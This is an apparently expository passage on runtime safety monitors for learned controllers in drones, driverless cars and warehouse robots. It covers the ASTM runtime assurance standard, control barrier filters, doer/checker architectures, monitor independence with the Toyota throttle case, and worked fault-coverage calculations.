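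Systems that prevent aircraft from flying into the ground use a similar principle. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* describes one that predicts one or more escape paths from the aircraft's position, speed, bank angle and response time, then compares them with a digital map of the terrain. When a collision is imminent, the system takes control and flies an escape manoeuvre. It returns control once the aircraft will clear the terrain by a sufficient margin. The US Air Force uses such a system on F-16s, and engineers have adapted the idea to small aircraft and drones.

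In a piloted aircraft, the untrusted component is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. Pilots consider the safety system a nuisance if it intervenes too early, but if it waits too long, small errors in its data could cause a crash.

The ground is an easy obstacle to avoid because it doesn't move. In traffic, the monitor would have to predict what other drivers will do, perhaps with a learned model, and choose among several imperfect escape maneuvers. Such decisions can make the monitor as hard to assure as the controller. Fenn and colleagues are more optimistic about cases where engineers can specify the decision rule precisely, because even a neural network that implements the rule may then be verifiable.

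### The ASTM standard for runtime assurance

ASTM, an American standards organisation, published the architecture for drones as standard F3269 in 2017. ASTM's store lists the second edition, F3269-21 from 2021, as active. This edition also suggests uses in crewed aircraft and ground systems.

The standard calls the main controller the "complex function". This can be a neural network, a commercial product whose source code is unavailable, or any other component that developers haven't assured by accepted aviation methods. Four assured components surround it.

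| Component | What it does | Example on a delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and passes on data that the other assured components can trust | Rejects a compass heading of 400° |
| Safety monitor | Detects behaviour that would take the aircraft out of its safe state, and selects who controls it | Detects that the drone will soon cross a boundary |
| Switch | Passes on the output of exactly one selected function | Disconnects the learned autopilot |
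| Recovery function | Provides an assured output that keeps the aircraft safe | Flies the drone to a landing site |

The input manager checks the range and consistency of the data, so it would reject an altitude that jumps by 50 m in a tenth of a second. It also reports how accurate and how old the data are, which the monitor needs to calculate its margins.

A monitor can have several parts, such as one for boundaries and one for the battery. If one part selects hovering and another selects landing, an arbitrator has to choose. The designer also needs a rule for when several recovery functions are available, such as choosing the one with the lowest risk.

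ASTM distinguishes the limits within which the aircraft is safe from the threshold at which the monitor reacts. Suppose a drone must stay within 500 m of its operator and the threshold is 450 m. Four outcomes are possible:

- The drone stays within 450 m, and the main controller keeps control.
- The drone passes 450 m, the recovery function brings it back, and the main controller resumes.
- The recovery function keeps the drone between 450 and 500 m but can't bring it back or can't safely return control. The drone continues safely under the recovery function.
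- The drone passes 500 m, which means that the runtime assurance has failed.

The 50 m between the two limits must cover the distance the drone travels during the whole recovery, including detecting the problem, selecting and starting a recovery function, switching to it, and turning the drone round. ASTM also advises designers to avoid frequent switching, to set an acceptable false-alarm rate, and not to use the architecture as a substitute for a good main controller.

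The monitor, switch and recovery function correspond closely to Simplex. The ASTM standard adds an input manager, which is useful because a correct switching rule doesn't help if its data are wrong. It is also more flexible than the basic design, since it allows several recovery functions, one of which can be a person. The designer still has to do the hardest work, which is to find the switching threshold and show that the recovery works from that point. ASTM requires the designer to determine the conditions under which both the monitoring and the recovery work, and to use the architecture only under those conditions.

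### A NASA drone

Ancel, Young and colleagues, in *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, apply these principles to an eight-rotor research drone. Safeguard, a monitor on isolated hardware, calculates five times a second the path the drone would fall along if it lost all power, and warns if that path crosses the boundary of the permitted area. Other software estimates risks such as losing navigation or the radio link.

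The drone should land at once if it may have lost navigation, return to its launch site or another prepared landing site if it has lost the command link, and hover if it gets too close to an obstacle. These reactions have an order of priority, so if the drone loses navigation near a building, it should land rather than hover.

If the likelihood of losing control is between 10% and 50%, the software's response also depends on the probability of a casualty on the ground. The drone continues when that probability is below 25%, heads for a prepared landing site when it is between 25% and 75%, and lands immediately when it is above 75%.

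The monitor is independent of the commercial autopilot, but it reacts by changing the autopilot's mode. This works if the autopilot is healthy and the drone is only in the wrong place. If the autopilot has crashed, it can't carry out a command to land. A full Simplex design would need a separate backup that can control the rotors and runs on hardware that the autopilot's failure can't disable.

### Safety filters

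A safety filter leaves the main controller in charge and changes its commands only as much as safety requires. For example, if the highest safe speed is 1.2 m/s, the filter reduces a command of 2 m/s to 1.2 m/s and passes on a command of 0.8 m/s unchanged.

Many filters use a control barrier function, written h. It is positive when the machine is safe with room to spare, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter allows a command only if it satisfies

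dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes under the command. The designer chooses the constant α, which sets how fast the machine may use up its remaining room. With α = 1 per second, h may fall at up to 2 m/s when 2 m remain, at up to 0.1 m/s when 10 cm remain, and not at all at the limit. The filter picks the permitted command u closest to the controller's command u₀, usually by minimising (u − u₀)².

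For the warehouse robot and a stationary pallet, let h = d − 0.7 m. The 0.7 m covers the sensor error of 0.1 m and the 0.6 m that the robot travels at full speed before a new command takes effect. Since h shrinks at the robot's speed, the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − 0.7)

| Distance to the pallet | Highest permitted speed (α = 1 per second) | Filter's output if the controller commands 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
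| 3.7 m | 3.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 2.7 m | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 1.7 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0 | 0 |

How large α can be depends on the robot's brakes. A robot that follows this speed limit slows at αv, which at 2 m/s and α = 1 is 2 m/s², the most its brakes can deliver. With α = 2, the filter would let the robot drive closer at full speed but would then require 4 m/s². The brakes couldn't deliver that, so the robot would hit the pallet even though the formula is still mathematically correct.

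The filter also limits the robot to low speeds near obstacles. At 1 m it permits only 0.3 m/s, whereas the braking calculation for the same robot permits 1.4 m/s. But the robot slows smoothly instead of braking as hard as it can. A designer can recover some speed by including the current braking distance in h, but this makes the filter more complicated to verify.

Sometimes no command satisfies the condition. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the limit becomes v ≤ d − 2.3. When the person is 2 m away, the robot would have to reverse at 0.3 m/s, which may be impossible or may endanger someone behind it. The designer has to specify a response for such cases. This robot can simply stop, since contact with a stationary robot doesn't violate the invariant, but an aircraft needs a backup.

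| | Switching to a backup | Filtering commands |
|---|---|---|
| After an intervention | The backup drives | The main controller still drives, within limits |
| Main controller crashes | The backup takes over | There is no command to correct, so the filter needs a default |
| Effect of a false alarm | The task may end | Usually a small delay or detour |
| What engineers must assure | Monitor, switch and backup | Filter, including its model of how the machine moves |
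| Typical difficulty | Repeated switching | No permitted command, or a robot stuck in front of an obstacle |

Filters suit frequent, small corrections, while switching to a backup is better when the controller has failed completely. It makes sense to combine them. The filter can correct a command that is slightly too fast, and the backup can take over if the filter finds no permitted command or has been making large corrections for several seconds.

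Designers can also correct the data that a controller uses. Fenn and colleagues describe a pattern called value overriding, which replaces an uncertain estimate with a safe worst case. If a network estimates with high uncertainty that the floor allows a deceleration of 2 m/s², the robot can use 1 m/s² instead and keep a longer distance. This requires a known worst case and a trustworthy measure of uncertainty, and learned networks often lack such a measure.

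Some versions accept more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky. Fenn and colleagues consider this unlikely to be acceptable for critical aviation functions, because it reduces a safety margin for unforeseen conditions. Recognising a low-risk situation may also require the same perception that the designers were unsure about.

### Doer, checker and fallback in driverless cars

Car engineers often divide the work among a doer, a checker and a fallback. The doer plans the car's path, and the checker tests whether that path is acceptable. The fallback continuously plans a path to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. A simple selector sends the doer's path to the steering and brakes, or the fallback's path if the checker rejects the doer's.

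The doer/checker design closely resembles Simplex, but the checker usually judges a complete planned path using its own picture of the road. Many driving functions have no single right answer, as a panellist notes in TTTech Auto's *We need to have redundancy*. The checker therefore doesn't need to find the best path, and instead applies acceptance criteria to the doer's plan. It can accept either a plan to overtake a cyclist or a plan to wait behind.

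The alternative is to run several complete controllers and choose a command by voting on their outputs. This works well for simple calculations, where correct computers should produce the same result. Two good driving programs, however, may produce different commands. If one steers left around a fallen branch and the other steers right, averaging their commands would steer the car into the branch.

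### The comparison by The Autonomous

The car-software company TTTech Auto started The Autonomous, an industry community, in 2019. The community's working group on safety and architecture published a comparison of designs for highly automated driving in late 2023. According to Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024), the group used six criteria: availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity, and safety when every part works as intended but performs inadequately.

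The candidates came from research and commercial publications. They included designs with a single channel, several equivalent channels, or channels with different roles. The group rated designs with a doer, checker and fallback as the most suitable. These designs keep the car able to drive after a fault and let developers divide a strict safety requirement among several components. The group considered making the components sufficiently independent a key challenge.

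That comparison was qualitative. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the dependability of four of the group's reference designs for a car that drives itself on motorways.

| Design | How it works | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Three complete driving channels; the car follows an output that at least two roughly share | Longest service if the channels rarely disagree; worst on safety and service if they disagree more often |
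| Shared checker | One checker tests the paths of both the doer and the fallback | Second on safety over the period studied, but short service because any failure ends the trip |
| Separate checkers | The doer and the fallback each have their own checker | Safest over the period studied, with fairly long service |
| AD-EYE | A second channel sets limits for the doer and contains a fallback whose output nothing checks | Less safe over the period studied, but most likely to end its service with a safe stop |

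In the model, complex components, such as a doer or a checker, fail once per 100,000 hours on average, and simple ones once per million hours. In the basic case, 30% of failures in complex components produce wrong outputs and the rest produce no output. If no usable path remains, the car carries out a stored stopping manoeuvre, which succeeds 85% of the time. The researchers calculated results for up to 35,000 hours, or almost ten years at ten hours a day, and for an unlimited period.

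With separate checkers, the car can keep driving on the doer after its fallback fails. The car stays in service longer but is exposed to a second failure. Over an unlimited period, this design therefore ended in an unsafe state more often than AD-EYE or the design with a shared checker, which try to stop after the first failure. The model includes no repairs, so the advantage of separate checkers in real cars would depend on how soon someone fixes the fallback.

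Voting did worst when the channels disagreed about once in 10,000 hours without any having failed, because each disagreement triggered the stored manoeuvre, which had a 15% chance of failure. Real planning programs with different designs could easily disagree much more often.

AD-EYE stayed in service longer when more of its failures produced wrong outputs, but this isn't an improvement. Drago and colleagues attribute the longer service time partly to the unchecked fallback, which can be faulty without anyone knowing, so the car keeps driving. A designer who looks only at time in service would miss this problem.

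The rankings help explain trade-offs, but they aren't predictions. The researchers did not validate the model on real systems, and they gave equivalent components the same failure rate in every design. Constant failure rates also describe random breakdowns better than systematic faults, such as a detector missing every pedestrian in a certain kind of clothing. Two of the five authors work at TTTech Auto, which also started the group that selected the designs, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

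### The KTH supervisor and channels that disagree

The KTH researchers propose a separate supervisor channel for driverless cars. The main channel does the normal driving. The supervisor has its own highly reliable sensors, a simpler model of the surroundings and enough driving ability to reach a minimal risk condition. One part monitors the main channel and triggers the takeover. Another continuously plans safe manoeuvres, so it is ready when the takeover happens.

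The main channel can also monitor the supervisor through a regular "live signal". If the signal stops, the car has lost its backup and should end the trip while the main channel still works. Without this signal, a failed supervisor might go unnoticed until the car needed it.

The proposal divides responsibility by the source of the danger. If another driver cuts in, the main channel should respond, because it has the better perception and planning. The supervisor takes over if the main channel doesn't respond or shows an internal error during its response. It looks for two kinds of evidence:

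- Internal evidence includes error reports, missing outputs and a car that doesn't follow its planned path.
- External evidence is a dangerous driving situation, such as a risk of collision in the next few seconds that exceeds a set limit.

External evidence can expose errors that the internal checks miss, but it is harder to interpret. The car may be too close to the vehicle ahead because its main channel has failed, or because the other driver has just braked and the main channel is already responding correctly. The supervisor could replace a good manoeuvre with a worse one if it takes over too early, or have too little room to respond if it waits too long.

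The researchers leave open whether the supervisor can make up for weak perception in the main channel. Simpler, more cautious perception might detect a pedestrian that the main channel missed, but it might also brake for a shadow. They also found it difficult to define constraints that cover all relevant hazards. Their paper proposes a design but doesn't report an implementation or test results, so it is better evidence of the design problems than of a solution.

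Disagreement is hardest to resolve when one channel detects an obstacle and the other detects an empty road. With two channels there is no majority, and the simpler one isn't necessarily right. Always following the more cautious channel is reasonable for the warehouse robot, which can slow to 1 m/s and take more scans, but on a motorway, braking hard for an object that isn't there could cause a crash. Slowing moderately can give the car time to resolve the disagreement, provided it still has room to stop if the obstacle is real.

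*The Safety Shell* (2023) proposes several driving channels and an arbitration method that selects among them, so that not every performance shortfall ends the automated trip. In numerical case studies, the design was at least as safe as the alternatives and kept automated driving available more of the time. These results support using more than one fallback, but the arbitrator then becomes a critical component, and its rules must stay simple enough to verify.

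### What companies have stated

A second system is more important when driving is learned, because a single model may turn sensor data directly into a planned path. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* calls this approach a new era of driving technology. In March 2025, the company announced Halos, a collection of its hardware, software and safety research for automated vehicles. NVIDIA says Halos includes an "advanced algorithmic safety layer".

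NVIDIA also recommends adding guardrails and good uncertainty estimates to generative AI in cars. It is exploring whether models that predict how a scene will develop can identify which anomalies require fail-safe behaviour and which the car can ignore. Such a model could prevent needless stops, but if it is learned too, it needs its own safety argument. The term "safety layer" doesn't specify whether the layer rejects, corrects or replaces the main model's path.

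The KTH researchers reviewed early safety reports from Waymo and General Motors and found that both companies duplicated all critical subsystems and used different designs for some of them, for example in independent collision-avoidance systems. The reports gave little detail on how the cars resolved inconsistencies between the duplicated channels, so an outside assessor can't tell whether a second system would override the main one in time.

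## Keeping the monitor independent of the controller

A monitor or backup protects the machine only if it still works when the controller fails. Suppose the warehouse robot's controller fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and its monitor is not working 0.1% of the time. If the two fail independently, the robot has an unprotected failure about once in a million hours. If 1% of the controller's dangerous failures also disable the monitor, the robot has an unprotected failure about once every 91,000 hours. A monitor ten times more reliable would only improve this to about 99,000 hours, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from common-cause failures, which disable the controller and monitor together.

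The aviation software standard DO-178B (1992) requires that the failure that causes the hazard not also disable the monitor or its means of protection. For example, if a frozen controller could make the robot hit someone, the freeze must not keep the monitor from braking. The monitor therefore can't rely on the controller to carry out the stop, and the controller must have no way to block the stop, even by mistake.

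The requirement allows some sharing. The warehouse robot's controller and monitor can draw on the same battery if the brakes engage when the power fails. On a drone, the loss of power is itself the hazard, so a shared battery would violate the requirement.

### Checking each resource

To check independence, the designer lists everything the monitor needs, from its sensors to the brakes, and traces each item back to its source. Two power supplies may draw on one battery, and two sensors may share a connector. For each item, the designer asks whether one cause could disable or mislead both the controller and the monitor. If so, the designer has to separate them or show that the robot stays safe when both fail. Where possible, the designer should then cause the failure on purpose and check that the robot stops.

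| Resource | One cause that defeats both sides | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Two laser scanners both miss a glass door | A different kind of sensor, such as ultrasound |
| Signal processing | A noise filter deletes a worker's legs from the scan | Raw readings for the monitor |
| Processor and memory | The planner overwrites the monitor's speed limit | A separate processor or protected memory |
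| Clock | The shared clock stops, so the watchdog never runs out | A second clock |
| Power | A voltage dip resets both computers while the wheels keep turning | Brakes that engage without power |
| Network | Camera data delays the monitor's stop request | A direct wire to the brakes |
| Actuators | The motor drive stops responding to any command | Brakes that bypass the motor drive |
| Development team | One engineer puts the same wrong braking formula into both programs | A second team and an outside review |
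| Requirements | Both specifications assume a dry floor | A separate hazard analysis and braking tests on wet floors |

The last two rows are easy to miss because no wiring diagram shows them. Using a second development team also helps less than one might expect. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on AI agents in power grids, cites experiments in which independently developed versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One likely reason is that different programmers find the same cases difficult. Giving the monitor a different task from the controller's probably helps more. For example, a program that only compares the available distance with the braking distance can't repeat a mistake in route planning.

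### Toyota's electronic throttle

In the 2005 Toyota Camry, the main processor calculated how far to open the electronic throttle, and a second chip monitored that processor. In 2013, an Oklahoma jury considered whether the throttle had caused a fatal crash in 2007. Two software experts testified for the plaintiffs that the monitor was not independent enough.

*A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) describes an accelerator pedal with two position sensors. Both signals entered through the same input block on the monitor chip, which passed them to the main processor. A fault in that block could therefore give both processors the same wrong pedal position. Koopman's remedy is to connect one sensor to each processor and have the processors compare readings.

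Barr (2013), in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, found a similar problem inside the main processor, whose source code his team had studied for about 18 months. One of the processor's 24 programs, called Task X at the trial, calculated the throttle opening and contained all five of the system's fail-safe modes. If a memory error stopped Task X, the driver lost control of the throttle and the car lost those safeguards at the same time.

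The remaining safeguards had gaps too. The watchdog detected the loss of only one task. When engineers deliberately stopped tasks in vehicle tests, 15 of the 24 tasks had at least one test in which no safeguard responded. The monitor chip's main checks had no information about what the driver wanted, so they couldn't detect a wrong throttle command that the motor carried out correctly.

Another check on the monitor chip could cut the engine after Task X stopped, but only when the brake pedal's state changed. If the driver was already braking when the task stopped, they had to take their foot completely off the brake to trigger it. In one test, the car accelerated past 145 km/h and no safeguard acted for 30 seconds. Barr proposed having the monitor chip reset the main processor if the driver is braking and the throttle isn't closing. The chip already had the necessary signals.

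A Toyota witness testified that the company did not receive the monitor chip's source code or review its software design.

People dispute whether any of this caused real accidents. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) identified two hypothetical ways the electronics could open the throttle without recording a fault. One was a software malfunction in the main processor that the monitor wouldn't detect. NASA's engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code and found no path to this.

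The other scenario required two precise electrical faults in the pedal sensors. In one pedal from a customer's car, a single tin whisker (a tiny metal crystal) had partly short-circuited the signals of two sensors that were supposed to be independent. A specific second fault would still have been needed to open the throttle. Measurements on six cars whose owners had complained showed no sign of the electrical paths this scenario requires.

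NASA concluded that the electronics were unlikely to have caused the large throttle openings that drivers had reported, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". When the U.S. Department of Transportation released the results in February 2011, its secretary was more definite, saying there was "no electronic-based cause" for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. The only known causes were pedals that stuck or were trapped by floor mats.

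Toyota also commissioned a study from the consultancy Exponent, which found no defect that could cause unintended acceleration and concluded that the car's safeguards would prevent it. The plaintiffs' experts countered that NASA had worked with incorrect information. For example, NASA believed that the main processor's memory had hardware error protection, which the 2005 car lacked.

Barr could not identify a specific software defect with certainty but considered an undetected failure of Task X more likely than not. The jury found for the plaintiffs and awarded them $3 million in compensation. The parties settled before the jury could consider punitive damages, and in 2014 Toyota still denied that the system was flawed.

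The vehicle tests are good evidence that one failure could remove both throttle control and most of the protection against its loss. They don't show how often this happened on the road, or that it caused the Oklahoma crash. The experts on both sides also worked for parties to the dispute.

Designers can learn from the case without settling what caused the crash, because faults that are rare in one car happen often across a large fleet. Koopman estimates 0.2 dangerous hardware faults per million hours for each chip. If 430,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, that is about 31 faults a year, or one every 12 days. The safeguards would catch some of these, but not a fault that disables its own safeguard.

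### Should the monitor share the controller's sensors?

Separate sensors protect the monitor from faults in the controller's sensors, but they usually give it less information. A laser scanner, for example, can't show that the controller is steering around a cyclist. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to pass a cyclist at a safe distance. An independent lane-keeping monitor could steer the car back towards the cyclist.

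A monitor that checks plans several seconds ahead should arguably use much the same sensors as the controller. If it builds its own picture of the road with conventional software, that picture will be less accurate and cause false alarms. If conventional software were good enough, the controller could use it too. A second learned system would have the same assurance problem as the first, and would probably get less money and testing.

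Jha and colleagues therefore want engineers to concentrate on checking the model of the surroundings that the controller and monitor use. The software uses this model to predict each sensor's next reading, then compares the prediction with the actual one. If a worker is 3 m from the stationary warehouse robot and walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the worker should be 2.84 m away a tenth of a second later. If the reading differs slightly, the software updates the model. If the worker suddenly vanishes, the software has to determine whether the sensor failed, the model was wrong or the surroundings changed unexpectedly, rather than simply delete the worker from the model. Uber's software in Tempe did something close to that deletion when it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions after each change of classification.

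The main weakness of this approach is that it misses errors that affect the prediction and the sensor reading in the same way. If the perception software can't detect red cars, the model contains none and so predicts none, and the sensor readings match the prediction. Jha and colleagues propose to look for such errors during development by driving a few million simulated miles and comparing the model with the simulated world. This can reveal the problem with red cars only if the simulation reproduces its cause. A radar with simple processing could detect a red car even if nobody had foreseen the problem. The paper includes no experiment or case study, so it doesn't show how well the method works on a real machine.

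The two sides partly agree, because Jha and colleagues endorse independent monitors for last-second protection and for checking that the machine is within its intended operating conditions. Both tasks differ from the controller's and are simple enough for conventional software. The warehouse robot could have one monitor with its own scanner for emergency braking and a second that checks routes using data shared with the controller. The second monitor would make stops rarer and gentler, but the safety argument wouldn't depend on it.

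Shared data is also less risky if the monitor can use it only to become more cautious. Jha and colleagues suggest adding "ghosts" to the model, such as a vehicle that might be hidden behind a truck. If nothing is there, the car has only slowed down unnecessarily. Similarly, the warehouse robot's monitor could let the camera network trigger a stop but never cancel one triggered by the scanner. This rule doesn't suit machines for which a needless stop is dangerous.

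*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) allows more sharing. Its verified safety layer protects against faults in one learned function and may use the output of another, provided that the two functions are independent and the machine needs the second one to be correct anyway. In the paper's example, a car with wrong lane data is already unsafe, so the safety layer can use the output of lane detection to check for obstacles and still keep its guarantee against faults in the learned obstacle detector.

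The proof assumes that the safety layer never produces a fault within its verified domain. The independence condition is also hard to meet in practice. For example, if lane detection and obstacle detection use the same camera, low sun could disable both.

### Where the learned function ends

A learned function usually includes ordinary software that prepares its inputs and converts its outputs. The designer has to decide which of these steps to treat as part of the untrusted function. Fenn and colleagues point out that developers may be tempted to put the monitor in the untrusted function too, because the preparation software often already checks ranges and handles missing values.

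Suppose the warehouse robot's preparation software replaces a missing laser reading with the scanner's maximum range of 8 m. The controller then plans a path through what looks like free space, and the monitor approves the path because it uses the same data. Even if the monitor's own code meets DAL A, the monitor as a whole can't be rated DAL A while it relies on preparation software developed to DAL C.

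There are three ways to draw the boundary:

- The boundary contains the model, the preparation software and the monitor. Everything inside must then meet the monitor's level, which is expensive, or the monitor drops to the controller's level, which defeats its purpose.
- The boundary contains only the learned model. Any preparation or conversion software that the monitor relies on must then meet the monitor's level.
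- A separate, highly assured component checks the raw inputs and passes them to both sides. Routine steps that only the model needs, such as rescaling pixel values, stay inside the boundary at the lower level.

The third option is usually best because it keeps the highly assured part small. The outputs need the same care. If the monitor approves a speed of 1 m/s and less assured software then converts the units wrongly, the wheels may receive a different command from the one the monitor checked.

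### Partitioning a shared chip

A separate computer for the monitor adds cost, weight and wiring, so manufacturers often run the monitor and controller on one chip. Partitioning gives each program its own memory, processor time and devices, and prevents other programs from using them. It can keep a crash or a stray memory write in the controller from affecting the monitor.

Partitioning can't prevent problems that affect the whole chip, such as overheating, a power failure or a design defect, or faults in the software that enforces the partitions, which the monitor and controller share. Programs in separate partitions can also slow each other down by competing for the connection to memory, and any resulting delay in the monitor adds to the margin the robot needs. Even perfect partitioning doesn't protect against a wrong sensor reading or requirement that the monitor and controller share.

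NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics, launched in 2026, offers two degrees of separation. NVIDIA says a hypervisor (software that divides one computer into several virtual ones) can run AI programs under Linux and safety functions under QNX, an operating system long used in certified safety systems. The platform's IGX Thor module also contains a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clocks, inputs and outputs, which NVIDIA describes as physically isolated from the main computing area. Other features restrict memory access and monitor the chip's clocks, voltage and temperature.

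A monitor on the safety island should survive more faults than one in a virtual machine, because it doesn't depend on the main processor, the main processor's power supply or the hypervisor. A robot maker that uses this platform still has to specify where each part of its monitor runs. If the island receives its distances from a neural network on the main processor, a fault in that processor can make those distances wrong.

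NVIDIA calls the island "SIL 3 capable", meaning that the component can support SIL 3, but a finished robot that uses it may not reach that level. The safety protocol for the sensor connection is rated SIL 2, so the whole chain couldn't be rated SIL 3 if the monitor depended on this connection alone. The note on how to use the platform for safety is available only under a confidentiality agreement, so an outside assessor can't check these claims from the public description.

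### Doubts an assessor should raise

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), working for the British defence laboratory Dstl, held workshops to collect doubts that could undermine such arguments for machines with learned components. The table lists some of their doubts about monitors, applied to the warehouse robot, with suggested evidence that would answer them.

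| Doubt | Example | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides depend on something outside the machine | A misplaced floor marker gives both the wrong position | A resource list that includes outside services, and tests with wrong data from them |
| Different sensors struggle in the same situation | Steam blinds both the camera and the laser | Joint failure rates from the same trials |
| Nobody has properly validated a confidence measure | The network misses a worker with high confidence | An independent review, and a new threshold after each retraining |
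| A component sends conflicting data | A faulty network switch gives the two sides different distances | A stated list of such faults, and tests that inject them |
| The monitor is sometimes too slow | Braking starts after 0.6 s instead of 0.3 s | Reaction times under the heaviest computing load |
| An overzealous monitor creates a new hazard | The robot stops in a fire door after a false alarm | A simulation of the whole site, with false alarms |
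| The monitor becomes outdated | New scanner software changes the readings | A repeat of the independence check after each change |

Joint failure rates are particularly important. Suppose a camera and a laser each miss 1% of workers. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same worker one time in 10,000. If half of each sensor's misses happen because of steam that blinds both, the rate is at least one in 200, which is 50 times higher. This difference would not appear in two separate test reports, each showing 99% detection.

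Bloomfield and colleagues also doubt that a confidence value the network computes as part of its prediction is different enough to serve as a monitor on its own. They accept that complete independence may be impossible. A developer can instead justify a certain degree of dependence and lower the confidence in the safety claim to match. If the monitor and controller share a camera, this is more credible than claiming that they are fully independent.

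The assessor should also see the monitor's source code, including any part that a supplier wrote, and the results of tests that disrupt the resources it shares with the controller. While the robot is moving, engineers can halt the controller, corrupt its memory, overload the network and briefly cut the power. For each test, the assessor needs the time from the fault to a standstill, because an alarm in a log doesn't show that the brakes worked.

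### What the standards require

General functional-safety standards apply to a monitor whether or not the controller is learned. IEC 61508 describes a "safety bag", a monitor with its own computer and its own specification. For cars, ISO 26262 lets developers divide a strict requirement between two components only if they can show that the components are sufficiently independent. The 1994 British MISRA guidelines for vehicle software advised developers to consider a separate monitor processor at the higher integrity levels.

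Standards specifically for AI are less settled. NVIDIA, which helps lead the work on ISO/IEC TS 22440, describes this specification for functional safety and AI as still emerging. For now, manufacturers have to combine the general standards with guidance such as *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2020), published by the Safety Critical Systems Club, a British professional network. It sets objectives for an autonomous system's architecture, including its fault tolerance. Developers should provide evidence that they have met each objective or explain why it doesn't apply. The guidance doesn't distinguish between levels of criticality, so it doesn't specify how much more independent a monitor should be in a driverless truck than in a slow warehouse robot. When the club published it, nobody had applied the objectives to a complete autonomous system.

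## Measuring fault coverage

Fault coverage is the probability that the monitor detects a harmful fault and its reaction prevents the harm. Hazard coverage is the share of identified hazards that have a workable rule, such as four out of ten for Sterela's monitor. A monitor can have a rule for nearly every identified hazard and still prevent only half of the accidents. To estimate fault coverage, engineers need evidence of how often each fault occurs and how the machine responds.

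Suppose the warehouse robot faces ten hazards. Its monitor catches 99% of the faults that lead to nine of them, but none that lead to the tenth, a person stepping out from behind a rack. The monitor's hazard coverage is 90%, but if the tenth hazard accounts for half of all dangerous events, the monitor's fault coverage is just under 50%.

### What the standards mean by coverage

In ASTM's standard for runtime assurance, coverage is a region of operation. Monitor coverage is the set of operating points at which designers have assured that a monitor detects misbehaviour. Recovery function coverage is the set of points at which they have assured that a recovery function keeps the aircraft safe. If there are several monitors or recovery functions, the designer combines their regions. The system's coverage is the overlap:

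system coverage = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)

For example, a delivery drone's monitor might work at any height up to 120 m. One recovery function can land the drone from up to 40 m, and another can fly it home from 60 m or higher. The system then covers two bands, 0 to 40 m and 60 to 120 m. The standard allows the gap between them but forbids relying on the architecture there, so the drone would have to climb through it under an assured controller.

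The covered region includes or excludes each operating point regardless of how often the drone flies there, so it doesn't give a probability. A sensor can also still break inside the region.

The functional-safety standards use a third term, diagnostic coverage. In IEC 61508, it is the rate of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. If a processor's self-tests detect nine out of ten of its dangerous failures, its diagnostic coverage is 90%. Under the standard, 60% is low, 90% is medium and 99% is high. ISO 26262 has a similar definition for cars, but it counts failures that a safety mechanism either detects or controls.

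Both standards apply the term "diagnostic coverage" mainly to random hardware failures. A memory test with 99% diagnostic coverage does not show that the monitor will stop a robot whose planner steers it towards a worker. An assessor who finds "99% coverage" on a data sheet should therefore ask which failures the figure covers.

### A worked example

Suppose the warehouse robot's controller fails dangerously 0.001 times per hour. The monitor detects 99% of these failures, and its reaction prevents harm in 95% of the detected cases.

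fault coverage = 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405

residual rate = 0.001 × (1 − 0.9405) ≈ 0.00006 per hour

A harmful failure now happens about once every 17,000 hours instead of once every 1,000. A fleet of 100 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year would have about 24 harmful failures a year instead of 400.

Most of the remaining harm comes from failed reactions. Raising detection from 0.99 to 0.999 would reduce the residual rate only to 0.00005 per hour, while raising the reaction's success from 0.95 to 0.99 would reduce it to 0.00002. The 0.95 has to come from runs in which the monitor detected a failure, because separate brake tests would miss the cases where the brakes work but the alarm comes too late.

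Now suppose that 5% of the dangerous failures also disable the monitor, perhaps through a shared power supply. The monitor can catch only failures among the other 95%:

0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0595) ≈ 0.00011 per hour

The fleet would have about 43 harmful failures a year, and the overall coverage falls to 89%.

### The cost of false alarms

Coverage does not account for needless stops. The monitor detects real faults 0.00099 times per hour. If it also stops the robot needlessly 0.01 times per hour, or once every 100 hours, only about 9% of its stops are justified. If each needless stop lasts five minutes, these stops take up less than 0.1% of the robot's working time.

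The danger that false alarms create can matter more. If one needless stop in 200 causes harm, for example because a tall load falls, false alarms add 0.00005 harmful events per hour, which nearly doubles the residual rate of 0.00006.

A more sensitive threshold can raise coverage but make the robot more dangerous. Suppose it raises detection from 0.99 to 0.999 but causes five times as many false alarms. Each hour, it prevents about 0.000009 more harmful failures but causes 0.0002 more harmful stops, so a designer who compared only the coverage figures would choose the worse setting.

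The acceptable false-alarm rate belongs in the specification of the larger system, such as the aircraft, as ASTM recommends. The monitor's designer can't judge the consequences of a needless intervention from the monitor alone.

### The Littlewood–Rushby bound

Measuring a detection rate requires many failures. For a very simple monitor, engineers may instead be able to argue that it probably never fails. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much such an argument supports a claim about the whole system's reliability.

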